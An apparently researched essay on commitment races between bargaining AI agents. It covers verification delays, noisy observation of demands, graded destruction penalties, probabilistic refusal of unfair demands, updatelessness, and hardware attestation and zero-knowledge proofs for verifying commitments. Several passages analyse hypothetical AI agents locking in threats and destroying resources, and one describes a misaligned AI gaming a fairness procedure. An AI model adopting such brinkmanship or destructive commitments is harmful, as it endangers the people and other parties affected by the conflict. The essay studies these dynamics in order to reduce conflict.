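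A less obvious assumption is that each agent chooses its policy in advance. An agent that could reconsider when its opportunity to commit came could take account of whether its opponent appeared to have committed. Suppose A's opportunity comes after 70 minutes, the delay is ten minutes, and A has seen no commitment from B, which it knows to be racing. B's opportunity must then have come in the last ten minutes or be still to come, so the probability of a collision is one half. Locking in 60 would bring A only 30 units on average, so it should take 40. Against an opponent that always races, A should stop racing halfway through the period. If it did, and B kept racing, the risk of conflict would fall from 19% to 9.5%.

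The effect of a verification delay depends only on its ratio to the time available. If fear of coming second leads both agents to act within the first 20 minutes of a 100-minute period, a ten-minute check takes up half of their time instead of a tenth. A commitment race can therefore make verification slower relative to the time available, even though the check itself takes no longer.

### When only one agent can see

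The delay can differ between the two agents. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) mentions a party who is "unavailable for the receipt of messages" after its example of bargaining by letter. Suppose no message can reach B before B commits, and A knows this. A's commitment can't deter B, because B won't learn of it in time. If A locks in 60, it is betting that B won't do the same. But A can still see what B has done, so A is the one that can avoid the collision, and B may get the larger share because it can't be reached.

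This only works if A knows that B is out of reach. Otherwise A will lock in 60 and expect B to give way. Schelling adds that B might also gain by pretending not to realise that messages aren't getting through, since A may then fear that B will commit without knowing that A already has.

He makes a similar point about commitments in an unfamiliar form. If B doesn't understand the ceremony by which A binds itself, and A knows this, then A also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. An AI agent that can't interpret another's code might benefit in the same way. But the advantage depends on only one agent having this limitation. If neither can interpret the other's code, they are again playing the 60/40 game with hidden moves.

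### Readings that may be wrong

In the example with the ten-minute delay, an agent knows nothing until it finishes checking and is then certain. A real inspection might leave some doubt, and Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

In the 60/40 game, suppose A chooses its demand first, and B then gets a reading of that demand that is right 99% of the time. Both agents expect A to demand 40 and B to demand 60. If A demands 60 instead, B will almost certainly get a reading of 60. But B was sure that A would demand 40, so it attributes the reading to error and demands 60 anyway. A can foresee this, so it demands 40. With perfect observation these expectations would not hold, because if A demanded 60, B would know it and demand 40.

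The equilibrium in which A takes 60 also survives, so noise makes the first mover's advantage in this game uncertain but does not remove it. In games that would have only one equilibrium in which neither player randomises if both moved at once, Bagwell's conclusion applies in full and moving first gains a player nothing.

The weak point is the assumption that B is almost certain A has not locked in 60. B should demand 60 only if it thinks the chance that A has done so is below 20%. Suppose B put that chance at 5% before looking. A reading of 60 would raise it to 84%, so B would accept 40. B would ignore the reading only if its initial estimate was below about 1 in 400, and few agents would have grounds for such confidence about a stranger.

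In a related objection, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, his game always has such an equilibrium close to the first mover's preferred outcome. If the first mover is a little unpredictable, the second mover has a reason to use its noisy observation of the first mover's choice.

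*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that also counts against the strong version of Bagwell's claim. Participants played four versions of a game similar to one of his examples, with signals of varying quality, and the results for experienced players did not support his prediction.

Costly observation raises the same difficulty. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) finds that in many standard games, if observing the first mover's action has even a small cost for the second mover, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action could not be observed at all. An agent that is sure what the other has done won't pay to check, and if it won't check, the other gains nothing by making its commitment observable. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) again finds that randomising can solve the problem. In its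 model of a contest, the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal, and there is an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

Inspecting a successor properly could take an AI agent a lot of time and computing power, which may matter more than a 1% error rate. An agent that skips the inspection because it is sure of the answer is in the same position as one whose inspection comes too late.

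### A claim of uncertain size

In the example above, B had to judge which of two demands A had made. Often the uncertainty is instead about how much A is taking. One country may not know whether another is building on a disputed island for civilian or military use, and a regulator may not know how much a new factory will pollute. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) bases a model on such cases, and in that model unclear demands cause conflict by themselves.

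Agents A and B are dividing 100 units. A claims an amount *x*, and B gets a reading of the claim that includes a random error. Any reading is possible after any claim, but high readings are more likely after high claims. If B then accepts the claim, A gets *x* and B gets 100 − *x*. If B rejects it, the result is conflict and both get nothing. A can claim more than 100, in which case accepting would leave B worse off than conflict. Each agent knows exactly what the other wants.

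Wolitzky proves that in any equilibrium where B ever accepts, A claims exactly 100. Suppose A were going to claim 90. B would know this in equilibrium and would gain 10 units by accepting, so it would accept after every reading, however high. But then A would claim more, since it could do so without any risk of rejection. If A were going to claim 110, B would never accept. That leaves 100, where B gets nothing whether it accepts or rejects, so it is willing to reject.

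B also has to reject some of the time, since A would otherwise claim more than 100. In the equilibrium with the least conflict, B accepts any reading up to a cutoff *s*\* and rejects anything higher. The cutoff must be strict enough to stop A from raising its claim and lenient enough to stop A from lowering it. Measure claims as shares of the whole, and let F(*s*\* | *x*) be the probability that a claim of *x* produces a reading no higher than the cutoff. A's average payoff is *x* × F(*s*\* | *x*). For a claim of 1 to be A's best choice, what A gains from a slightly larger claim must equal what it loses through extra rejections:

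F(*s*\* | 1) + Fₓ(*s*\* | 1) = 0

Here Fₓ is the rate at which the chance of acceptance changes as the claim grows, and it is negative. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation θ, the condition becomes φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) = θ, where *z* is the distance from the claim to the cutoff in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the area to the left of *z*. Conflict occurs with probability 1 − Φ(*z*). Solving this for several values gives:

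| Standard deviation of B's reading | Highest reading B accepts | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 110 | 2% |
| 10 units | 117 | 4.5% |
| 50 units | 126 | 30% |
| 100 units | 70 | 62% |

(Wolitzky's text gives a 70% chance of agreement when the *variance* is 0.5. His condition gives that figure when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 56% when the variance is.)

If A could claim 99 units and prove it, B would accept and both would be better off. But B sees only the noisy reading, so A doesn't gain by asking for slightly less. With a standard deviation of 10 units, lowering the claim from 100 to 99 reduces the chance of rejection from 4.5% to 3.7%, but A receives one unit less whenever B accepts, so A's average payoff would fall from about 95.5 to 95.4. Claiming 105 would reduce it further, to about 93.

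A cannot prevent conflict by telling B that its claim is low, because A wants B to believe this whatever the claim really is. A payment that B can see can prevent conflict, but it must be large enough to cover the most that A could secretly take. For example, if A can claim at most 130 units and can visibly hand over 30, there is an equilibrium in which A claims 130, hands over 30, and B accepts after every reading, because accepting can no longer leave B worse off than conflict would.

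Wolitzky points out that this kind of conflict doesn't fit any of Fearon's explanations for war. No one has private information about strength or resolve, and the resource is perfectly divisible. Conflict fades away as the readings become more precise, and commitment keeps its value, unlike in Bagwell's argument. Bagwell assumes that the second mover has a single best reply to the first mover's action, but here B is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so it can let its decision depend on the reading.

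The percentages above are the lowest possible in the model at each level of noise. The model also always has an equilibrium in which A claims too much and B rejects everything. Wolitzky concentrates on the equilibrium with the least conflict because it approaches the usual prediction for perfectly clear offers as the noise vanishes, and because it is the only one that remains if B cares slightly about the reading itself. But he concedes that other small changes to the model favour other equilibria. For example, if B's taste for accepting varies at random, A claims as much as it can in the only equilibrium without randomising.

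### Who benefits from clarity

In Wolitzky's one-round game, B has little reason to want more precise readings, because its average payoff is zero however precise they are, and A gets all the benefit of greater precision. This could be a problem for AI agents if the agent that has to do the verifying gains nothing from it.

B can do better if the agents meet repeatedly and both can see the readings. Suppose A claims 60 in each round, and both agents treat a certain reading as the limit. If the reading exceeds it, B rejects the claim, even though accepting would give B 40 units in that round. If B accepted, A would see that B had let the high reading pass, and lasting conflict would follow. Rejections can also lead to lasting conflict, which gives A a reason not to claim more than 60. Wolitzky compares this to Schelling's trip wire.

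If only B sees the readings, A can't tell when B has ignored one. B would then accept a claim of 60 whatever it read, so A would claim more, and in the equilibria that Wolitzky studies A always ends up claiming the whole 100. Conflict can still be rare if both agents care enough about the future. Wolitzky's 2022 version of *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* therefore suggests that attackers might be easier to deter if firms and governments, which often conceal that they have been hacked, were more open.

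He also finds that if a single rejection leads to permanent conflict, then conflict is certain to come eventually, whether or not A can see the readings. If the risk of rejection ever became negligible, A would gain by claiming as much as it could. Some risk therefore has to remain, and over enough rounds it leads to a rejection.

Both agents make demands in the 60/40 game, and Wolitzky also models this case, with the agents taking turns making demands until one accepts. Among the equilibria where behaviour doesn't change from round to round, an agent's best and worst outcomes both improve when the other agent sees its demands more clearly, and when the agent sees the other's demands less clearly.

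A simpler game, in which demands fail with fixed probabilities, shows why. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, that A's demands fail 10% of the time, and that B's fail 30% of the time. A can demand 63 units when its turn comes, but B can demand only 45. If each agent's demands failed 20% of the time, both could demand 54. B is in a weak position because if it refuses A's demand, it must make its own, which has a 30% chance of failing. Wolitzky imagines a firm whose skilled lawyers make its offers clear and whose busy chief executive is known to give counteroffers little attention.

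Wolitzky's agents benefit from making their own demands clear, which reduces the risk of conflict, but also from choosing not to look at the other agent's demands, which increases it. Allowing counteroffers doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. With a standard deviation equal to the whole resource, B accepts 38% of the time when A makes the only offer. When the agents take turns making offers and delay reduces their payoffs as much as in the example above, less than 10% of offers succeed.

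### Chances to commit that come at random

Wolitzky's agents know each other's preferences but can't see each other's demands clearly. Yao (2024), in *Brook no compromise*, studies the reverse, in which agents see a commitment immediately but don't know which of the others would rather have no deal than give way. One of her examples is the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Republican leaders in the US House were confident that their most conservative colleagues would accept a partial repeal, and brought it to the floor. Those colleagues withheld their votes, the leaders withdrew the bill, and the Act, which both groups disliked, stayed in force.

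In Yao's model, two groups both dislike the status quo but prefer different reforms, and they must agree on one of the two to replace it. A *soft* group would accept the other's reform rather than keep the status quo, and a *hard* group would not. Chances to commit arrive at random, and a group can let one pass without anyone knowing. A group that commits permanently rules out the other's reform, and the other group must immediately accept or refuse the remaining one.

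A hard group commits as soon as it can. A soft group has a reason to wait, because a hard opponent would probably commit early, so continued silence suggests a soft one. If a hard opponent commits first, the soft group accepts and both escape the status quo. But if the soft group waits too long, a soft opponent may commit first and leave it with the worse reform. In equilibrium, the soft group passes up every chance to commit until a certain time, then takes the first one after that.

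With the payoffs of the 60/40 game, a soft agent stops waiting when the odds that its opponent is hard fall to

½ × (*h* + *s*)/*h* × (60 − 40)/(40 − 0),

where *h* and *s* are the rates at which hard and soft agents get chances to commit. Suppose hard agents get one chance an hour on average, soft agents get one every two hours, and an opponent is equally likely to be either. The odds start at 1 and must fall to 0.375, which takes about 59 minutes. When a soft agent meets a hard one, they then fail to agree 12.5% of the time. If the soft agent had not waited, they would have failed a third of the time.

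Yao also allows for leaks that reveal a group's type. Soft groups respond to the risk of exposure by waiting longer to commit. If soft agents in the example were exposed once every two hours on average, the wait would double to nearly two hours. Leaks would tend to expose soft opponents, so an opponent that had neither committed nor been exposed would be harder to classify, and a soft agent would need more time to be confident that committing was safe. Yao finds that leaks make soft groups better off on average, because avoidable failures happen when these groups commit too early.

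Two soft groups never collide in this model, because whichever commits second would already have seen the first one's commitment. The racing agents in the 100-minute example are both willing to settle for 40, but they still collide because of the delay. Yao's groups can take silence as a sign that the other side is likely to give way. But to an agent that knows its opponent is racing and has only 100 minutes to commit, silence late in the period is a warning that the opponent may have just locked in its demand.

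## The case that capable agents will avoid the collision

Kokotajlo's agents collide because they hurry to commit, and the racing agents in the 100-minute example collide because neither can see the other's commitment in time. Some writers on AI expect very capable agents to avoid both problems. An agent can choose when to look at the other's commitment. It can refuse unfair demands often enough that making them isn't worthwhile. And if it always acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, it may not need to commit early at all.

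DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argues that agents may end up in conflict even though it always leaves both worse off than some deal they could have made. An agent has to choose its demand while it is still unsure about the other agent, and a risky demand may then be its best bet. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for expecting this are weak and overconfident.

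### Choosing when to look

The boldest of these arguments is in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025. The post describes a hypothetical case in which two artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AIs far more capable than people, are in distant parts of the universe and bargain by simulating each other.

On this account, an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other agent and reads that agent's commitment, and before its own thinking has used so much computing power that nobody else could simulate it. The agent decides when to run the simulation, and the second deadline is extremely far off, so it has plenty of time to think.

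Stories about commitment races often include an agent so simple that anyone who thinks about it can tell it will never back down. The post calls such an agent a rock with an ultimatum, and argues that real agents of this kind would have no power. Either they are stupid, or a smarter agent made them and the bargaining is really with that agent.

If A won't look at B's commitment until A has made its own, B gains nothing by locking in 60 early. Both agents deliberately arrange the advantage that Schelling's party had by accident when it couldn't receive messages. They then have to choose compatible demands without seeing each other's. According to the post, they would probably do this by aiming for an obvious fair split, such as half each, since superintelligent agents would understand their own biases and each other's.

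Declining to look removes the hurry, but it also makes the verification delay last the whole negotiation. In the 100-minute example, a delay that long put the agents back in the 60/40 game with hidden moves, where the outcome depends on how well they guess each other's moves.

An agent may also find it harder to avoid learning about the other's commitment when the other is nearby. A superintelligence can decide not to simulate a stranger across the universe, but an AI agent negotiating over a shared computing cluster might hear about the other's commitment from a developer or from the other agent. DiGiovanni's 2026 model leaves open whether agents can force each other to verify commitments.

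### A penalty that grows with the overlap

The April 2025 post adds a rule to keep losses small when the guesses are slightly off. Suppose each agent has locked in a demand for 51 of 100 units, leaving 49 for the other. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 units. It then destroys another half unit for every unit its own holding falls short of 51.

The first step brings each agent down to 49. Each is now 2 units short of 51, so each destroys one more unit of the other's holding, which leaves 48. The shortfall is now 3, so the extra destruction rises to 1.5 units and leaves 47.5. The steps keep shrinking and the agents end with 47 each. If both demand *x* and each ends with *s*, then

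*s* = (100 − *x*) − ½(*x* − *s*), which gives *s* = 200 − 3*x*.

Two demands of 60 therefore leave 20 each, compared with nothing under all-out conflict. Two demands of 67 or more still destroy everything.

The same algebra covers unequal demands. Each agent ends with its own demand minus twice the overlap, which is the amount by which the two demands together exceed 100, or with nothing if the result is negative. In the earlier example of two definitions of fairness, one agent asked for two thirds of the computing capacity and the other for half. This rule would leave them with a third and a sixth, and the other half of the capacity would be lost.

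The half unit is meant to discourage gambling. If agents destroyed only the excess, an agent could demand 70 at no risk. Against an opponent that asked for 51, it would end with 49, which is the most it could have got anyway, and against one that asked for only 30, it would get the full 70. With the extra penalty, demanding 70 against 51 leaves it with 28 instead of 49. But a heavier penalty would be dangerous. If each agent destroyed a full unit for every unit of shortfall, the steps would never shrink, and even two demands of 51 would end with nothing left.

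The rule reduces the loss from a collision but doesn't determine how the agents divide the 100 units, since any two demands that add up to 100 are still an equilibrium. Smaller losses also encourage bolder demands. If a collision in the 60/40 game leaves each agent with 20 units, demanding 60 is the better choice whenever the other agent is less than one third likely to do the same. The threshold was one fifth when a collision left them nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, collisions rise from 4% to 11% of encounters, and each agent's average falls from 48 units to about 47.

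That comparison is a little unfair to the post because it allows only two demands, while the post stresses that real bargainers have a middle option that the drivers in Chicken lack. If both agents can demand 50 and each expects the other to do so, an agent that asked for 60 would get only 40. But this again assumes that each knows what the other will do.

### The flaw its author found

The post's author soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April 2025 gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The author worried that an agent thinking hard about what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other agent quite accurately. The other agent could then influence the first before it committed, even though the first had run no simulation.

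Three days later the author reported a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose A has resolved never to yield to a rock. A could do better by adding an exception for any agent that became a rock before it had any idea that A would make the exception. Yielding to such an agent gets A 40 units, while refusing gets it nothing. The exception can't have encouraged the agent to become a rock, because the agent didn't know about it, so A seems to lose nothing by adding it.

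But if agents like A make this exception, an agent that commits to a large demand without thinking about anyone else will get what it asks for. This rewards committing in ignorance, so the race may resume. The author concluded that commitment races might remain a serious problem after all, and kept only a much smaller claim, that the graded penalty can prevent a disaster when both sides race and their demands overlap a little.

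A commenter on the post gave a different reason for optimism. Refusing to yield to a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents usually yielded to rocks, schemers would turn themselves into rocks and hide their origins. Others would then learn to suspect every rock and stop yielding. The post's author thought this might better explain why races end fairly, but became less sure that they do. Refusal can deter an agent only if it had some idea, when it committed, that others would refuse. The author suggested that even a fairly simple mind might anticipate this, because a more complex agent's decisions may be built from simpler procedures that the simpler mind can imagine.

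### Refusing some unfair demands

An agent that rejects anything worse than an even split gets nothing from a partner that honestly believes it deserves 51%, while an agent that accepts any offer encourages partners to demand large shares. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed a policy between these extremes in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013).

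In Yudkowsky's example, two programs that can read each other's code get 12 points each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they fail to agree. Suppose the first offers a deal that gives itself 14 and the second 9. The second should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads its code will offer the same deal. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the first 11. The first then gets less than the 12 it would have had from the fair deal, so it gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggested that each agent list outcomes, starting with the one it thinks fair, with each step down the list more unfair to itself and worse for the other agent. Two agents with somewhat different ideas of fairness should then find an outcome both can accept.

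That version contains no probabilities, but they appear in *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article that credits the idea to Yudkowsky in private discussion. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The second player might accept a $4 offer with 83% probability. The proposer would then average 83% of $6, or $4.98, slightly less than the $5 it could get by offering an even split.

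In general, an agent that thinks 50 units fair should accept a demand of *x* with a probability just under 50/*x*. For a demand of 60 this is just under 5/6. Yudkowsky later used the rule in a novel, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the passage with a 6:4 split and the same 5/6. The demanding agent averages just under 50 whatever it asks for, and the accepting agent does worse as the demand grows:

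| Demand | Accept slightly less often than | Chance of conflict | Average for the agent that faces the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 17% | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 29% | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 38% | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 44% | 6 |

This improves on fighting over every unfair demand. An agent that faces a demand of 60 still gets 33 units on average, and the other agent gains nothing by demanding it. But if A sincerely believes its fair share is 60 and B believes it is 50, they still end in conflict about one time in six, nearly as often as the two racing agents with a ten-minute verification delay.

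The rule also has to be stricter if some agents are more lenient. *Ultimatum Game* describes a population where most agents accept a demand for 70% of the money 70% of the time, so a proposer who demands 70% averages slightly less than half. If more than one agent in 14 accepts 90% of the time instead, the same demand averages more than half across the whole population. The other agents then have to refuse more often to bring the average back down, even though they may never meet the lenient ones.

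Randomised refusal is also hard to verify, because a single acceptance is weak evidence of how likely refusal was. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of an employee who told a manager the odds of staying in the job after each possible performance rating, such as 90% after an average one. The employee received an average rating and stayed after rolling a ten-sided die. The manager never saw the roll, and the firm declined an offer to make it verifiable. Two AI agents with more at stake might not trust a roll they couldn't check.

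### Whom refusal can deter

The rule works by changing what the other agent expects when it chooses its demand. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer that had locked in its offer before it knew whom it would face. Announcing the odds of refusal can't change that offer, so the responder has to decide whether to carry out a refusal that can no longer do any good in this encounter.

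*Ultimatum Game* argues that an agent should carry out its threat to reject an unfair split if somebody designed the proposer to be stubborn, since giving in would reward the design. If a robot refuses to take less than 90% of the money, an agent should offer it that much at most 55% of the time. But rejecting a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain would be silly, and an agent may not be able to tell which kind of stubbornness it faces. The troubling exception in the April 2025 post concerns agents between these two cases, which somebody designed without thinking of the agent they would meet. *Ultimatum Game* also concedes that two agents of the type it favours might slide into "precommitment warfare", and that nobody has derived a formal solution.

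DiGiovanni considers the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject other demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He grants for the sake of argument that all agents looking for a fair division would find the same one. Even then, he thinks the advice works only if nearly all capable agents follow it, or if the other agent looks at one's policy and picks its best response to it.

The agent following the advice does not itself meet the second condition, because it refuses to adjust its policy to the other agent's for fear of exploitation. The other agent may refuse for the same reason. An agent might expect many others to give in to an unconditional demand, and so demand more than half without considering how likely anyone is to refuse.

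On the first condition, DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect agents to converge on one way of bargaining. They may face important negotiations before they are capable enough to work out the best method. Even agents with the same theory of rational choice may model a negotiation differently or notice different evidence. The best method also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories may end up with different methods.

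He also doubts that every agent would agree to Yudkowsky's procedure of stepping down a list of outcomes. He gives the example of an AI with human-friendly goals, called Friendly, facing a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will give way, and doesn't mind conflict very much. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst conflict can't happen and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could commit not to raise its demand, but to check this, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. That may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

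DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand and because evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical divisions. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident that AI agents with very different values will find the risk of conflict too high to make extreme demands.

### Acting on a policy chosen in advance

An updateless agent, which keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance, seems to have no reason to race to commit first. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains the attraction with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, an agent can choose whether to pay $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An agent that considers only what it can still gain would keep its $100 after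 heads, so it would receive nothing on tails. An updateless agent would pay after heads without needing a binding promise.

Now suppose that A is updateless and learns that B has locked in a demand of 60. A follows the policy that would have looked best before it knew this. If that policy is to refuse such demands, because refusing would have discouraged B from making them, A refuses. Learning about B's commitment doesn't weaken A's position, so A doesn't need to commit first and can think for as long as it likes.

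DiGiovanni accepts part of this. If agents can behave this way and can prove it to each other, which he considers a big assumption, they should avoid commitments that are foolish even by their own standards. An agent that had never considered someone else's definition of fairness could adopt the policy that a wiser version of its past self would have chosen. Doing so might have prevented the war between Kokotajlo's two AIs.

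But he thinks a more basic problem remains. A policy of accepting B's large demands gives B a reason to make them, so A may prefer a policy that ignores B's demand. B has the same reason to ignore A's. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are playing simultaneous Chicken again, and each will demand 60 if it expected from the start that the other would settle for 40. Nothing guarantees that they started with the same expectations about which of them would settle.

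Soto describes this as a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent that responds to what it learns about the other can avoid a collision, but the other can exploit those responses. The first agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Even working out the incentives in a game reveals something about what the other player will do. This tempts an agent in a commitment race to cut its thinking short.

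Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the hard part is deciding beforehand which actions should depend on which information. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently. Choosing such a policy therefore carries the same risk as any other early commitment, and in DiGiovanni's 2026 model, resolving to be updateless is itself a commitment.

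Soto also questions the general expectation that a superintelligence will find a solution. As a Go player improves, it gets easier to beat a person but not to beat a copy of oneself. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, because greater intelligence helps agents find ways to cooperate and also ways to get a little more than their share. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on one approach to updatelessness and coordinate easily, though he thinks most deliberation is probably safe in practice.

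### Whether the agents' expectations match

All of these arguments rely on agents expecting the right things of each other. Declining to look works if both agents expect an even split. Refusal deters a demand if the agent making it expects to be refused often enough. If A thinks B will accept 60 nine times in ten, A expects to average 54 and makes the demand, even if B actually accepts just under 5/6 of the time and the true average is just under 50. Updateless agents avoid conflict if the policies they choose in advance happen to be compatible.

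Capability does not guarantee that agents will avoid the collision. Suppose A and B have each dealt for years with agents that gave way nine times in ten. Each would estimate a 10% chance that the other insists on 60, and in the 60/40 game that estimate made conflict certain. Both estimates are reasonable given each agent's experience. A might realise that B has had the same experience and will demand 60, in which case A should take 40. But B could reason the same way and settle for 40, in which case A should demand 60. A can continue this reasoning indefinitely without learning where B will stop.

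Two copies of the same AI would be better able to avoid the collision if each knew the other was a copy. Each could assume that the other would reach the same answer, which makes an even split the natural choice. Agents with a long shared history or similar training might be able to assume nearly the same. The optimistic arguments are weakest for strangers with different origins.

Economists usually get past the problem by assuming an equilibrium, which in effect means assuming that each agent has correctly guessed what the other will do. This is reasonable when people have played a game many times or have agreed on what to do, but much less so for two AIs that meet once and commit before they can talk. In Nash's demand game, A could demand 60 because one equilibrium gives A 60, while B demands 60 because another gives B 60, and they would collide.

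DiGiovanni's June 2026 model does not assume that agents reach an equilibrium, hold accurate beliefs, or converge on any particular theory of rational choice. Before time T, the point at which both agents know each other's programs, each decides under uncertainty what to commit to, what to find out about the other, and how much to prepare. DiGiovanni calls dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining.

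A follow-up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, proposes asking what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other. It recommends spelling out which commitments they would expect to have good consequences, rather than relying much on general notions of what they would find exploitative. On this approach, the case for refusing unfair demands 17% of the time is only as strong as the reasons to expect that other agents will anticipate that policy.

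In the model, refusing to learn of the other agent's commitments can also backfire. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she is committed to it. Bob may lock in a high demand in the meantime, hoping to influence her. Alice could discourage him by blocking herself from learning of his commitments until her program is ready. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because Bob might do the same. Each would then be waiting for the other to notice that threats are useless, and neither could find out whether the other had noticed.

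The model may be too pessimistic. Only two agents interact at a time, so it leaves out reputation, which is one way for agents to learn what to expect of each other. DiGiovanni also sets aside the possibility that human developers choose to train their AIs to be cooperative. If developers did this widely and openly, an agent could have good reason to expect a fair demand even from a stranger.

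## Making commitments quicker and surer to verify

Agents that can't predict each other's demands could still avoid a collision if each quickly learned what the other had done. In the 100-minute example, the risk of collision came from a check that took ten minutes. Some checks used in computer security take about a second. Shortening a long delay only partway can make things worse, because it may encourage agents to race, but a delay close to zero removes nearly all the risk in that example.

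Suppose again that A has set its successor to refuse anything under 60. Before settling for 40, B needs to know that this commitment exists, what it demands, when A made it, and that A can't undo it. A copy of the successor's instructions wouldn't prove any of this, because A might be running different ones.

### Checking what software is running

*Remote attestation* lets one party check what software is running on another party's machine. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a feature of some processors that isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. *SoK* (2025), a review of such systems in public clouds, describes Intel's version. If A ran its successor on one of these machines, the check would go roughly as follows:

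1. As the machine starts, a protected module records a *hash* of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The module can record further hashes while the machine runs.
2. When B asks for evidence, the module puts these hashes into a report.
3. Another component confirms that the report came from the same machine and signs it. A chain of certificates links the signature to Intel, so B can tell that the hardware is genuine.
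4. B compares the hashes with those of the code that A has published. If they match, the machine is running that code.

B can also send a random number for the signed report to include, so that A can't answer with an old one.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting an Intel machine with a graphics processor takes 1.16 seconds on average. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports about 1.1 seconds for a machine without a cloud provider's software and 0.05 seconds for one on Google Cloud, and suggests that caching may explain the gap. With a delay of 1.16 seconds, two racing agents in the 100-minute example would collide in 0.04% of encounters. But if fear of coming second led both to act within ten seconds, they would collide in 22% of encounters.

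B also has to decide what to measure. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each task. A could keep the same model and change "60" to "40" in the prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking all three just before the model runs. So far its checks exist only in a simulation, without signed hardware reports, and they don't cover other agents to which a request is later passed. If A's successor handed the negotiation to another agent, B would have to start the verification again.

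If A keeps its code secret, B learns very little from attestation alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having someone audit the code and publish the findings with the code's hash. B then knows that the findings apply to any machine that attests to the same hash. The audit can take weeks without adding to the verification delay if A arranges it before locking in.

Agents from different developers may also run on different hardware. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system in which Intel and AMD machines can attest to each other. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) covers another system, in which agents include their attested identity in their messages so that others can check it before working with them.

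A could still undo its commitment by switching the machine off a minute after the report and sending a different successor that accepts 40. To rule this out, A would have to give up its other ways of making a deal, for instance by giving the attested program sole authority to sign one. The hardware can fail too. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list several demonstrated attacks on trusted execution environments, including some that exploit the timing of a processor's memory use.

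### Proving what a model computed

A hash identifies a large model exactly, but B can't tell from it whether the model will turn down 59. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, A can show B that a computation gave a certain result while keeping its inputs secret, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The proof is mathematical, so B doesn't have to trust A or the maker of A's processor.

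These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives times for an existing system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and *DiFR* (2025) cites times for it on a 13-billion-parameter model. The last column below shows how often two racing agents would collide if they had 100 minutes and each would give way only after receiving this evidence.

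| Evidence | Measured time | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on Google Cloud | 0.05 seconds | Under 0.01% |
| Attestation of an Intel machine with a graphics processor | 1.16 seconds | 0.04% |
| Proof of one run of the 7-billion-parameter model | 388 seconds to produce, 2.4 to check | 13% |
| Proof of one run of the 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds to produce | About 25% |

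A language model normally runs once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving an output of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, plus 23 days to generate the cryptographic fingerprints that the proofs refer to. The 23 days may be too pessimistic because, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the fingerprint of a published model's weights has to be computed only once and can be reused in later audits.

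Researchers are trying to make the proofs smaller and faster to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layers and keeps each piece under 4 kilobytes. In its tests on small models, proving one type of component took about 6.3 seconds regardless of the model's width, but proving attention, the component that relates words to one another, took longer as width increased. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is far faster, taking 5.8 milliseconds to fix a record of the whole run and about 12 milliseconds to verify part of it. But B sees only a path through the network, so a single check is presumably weaker evidence than a full proof.

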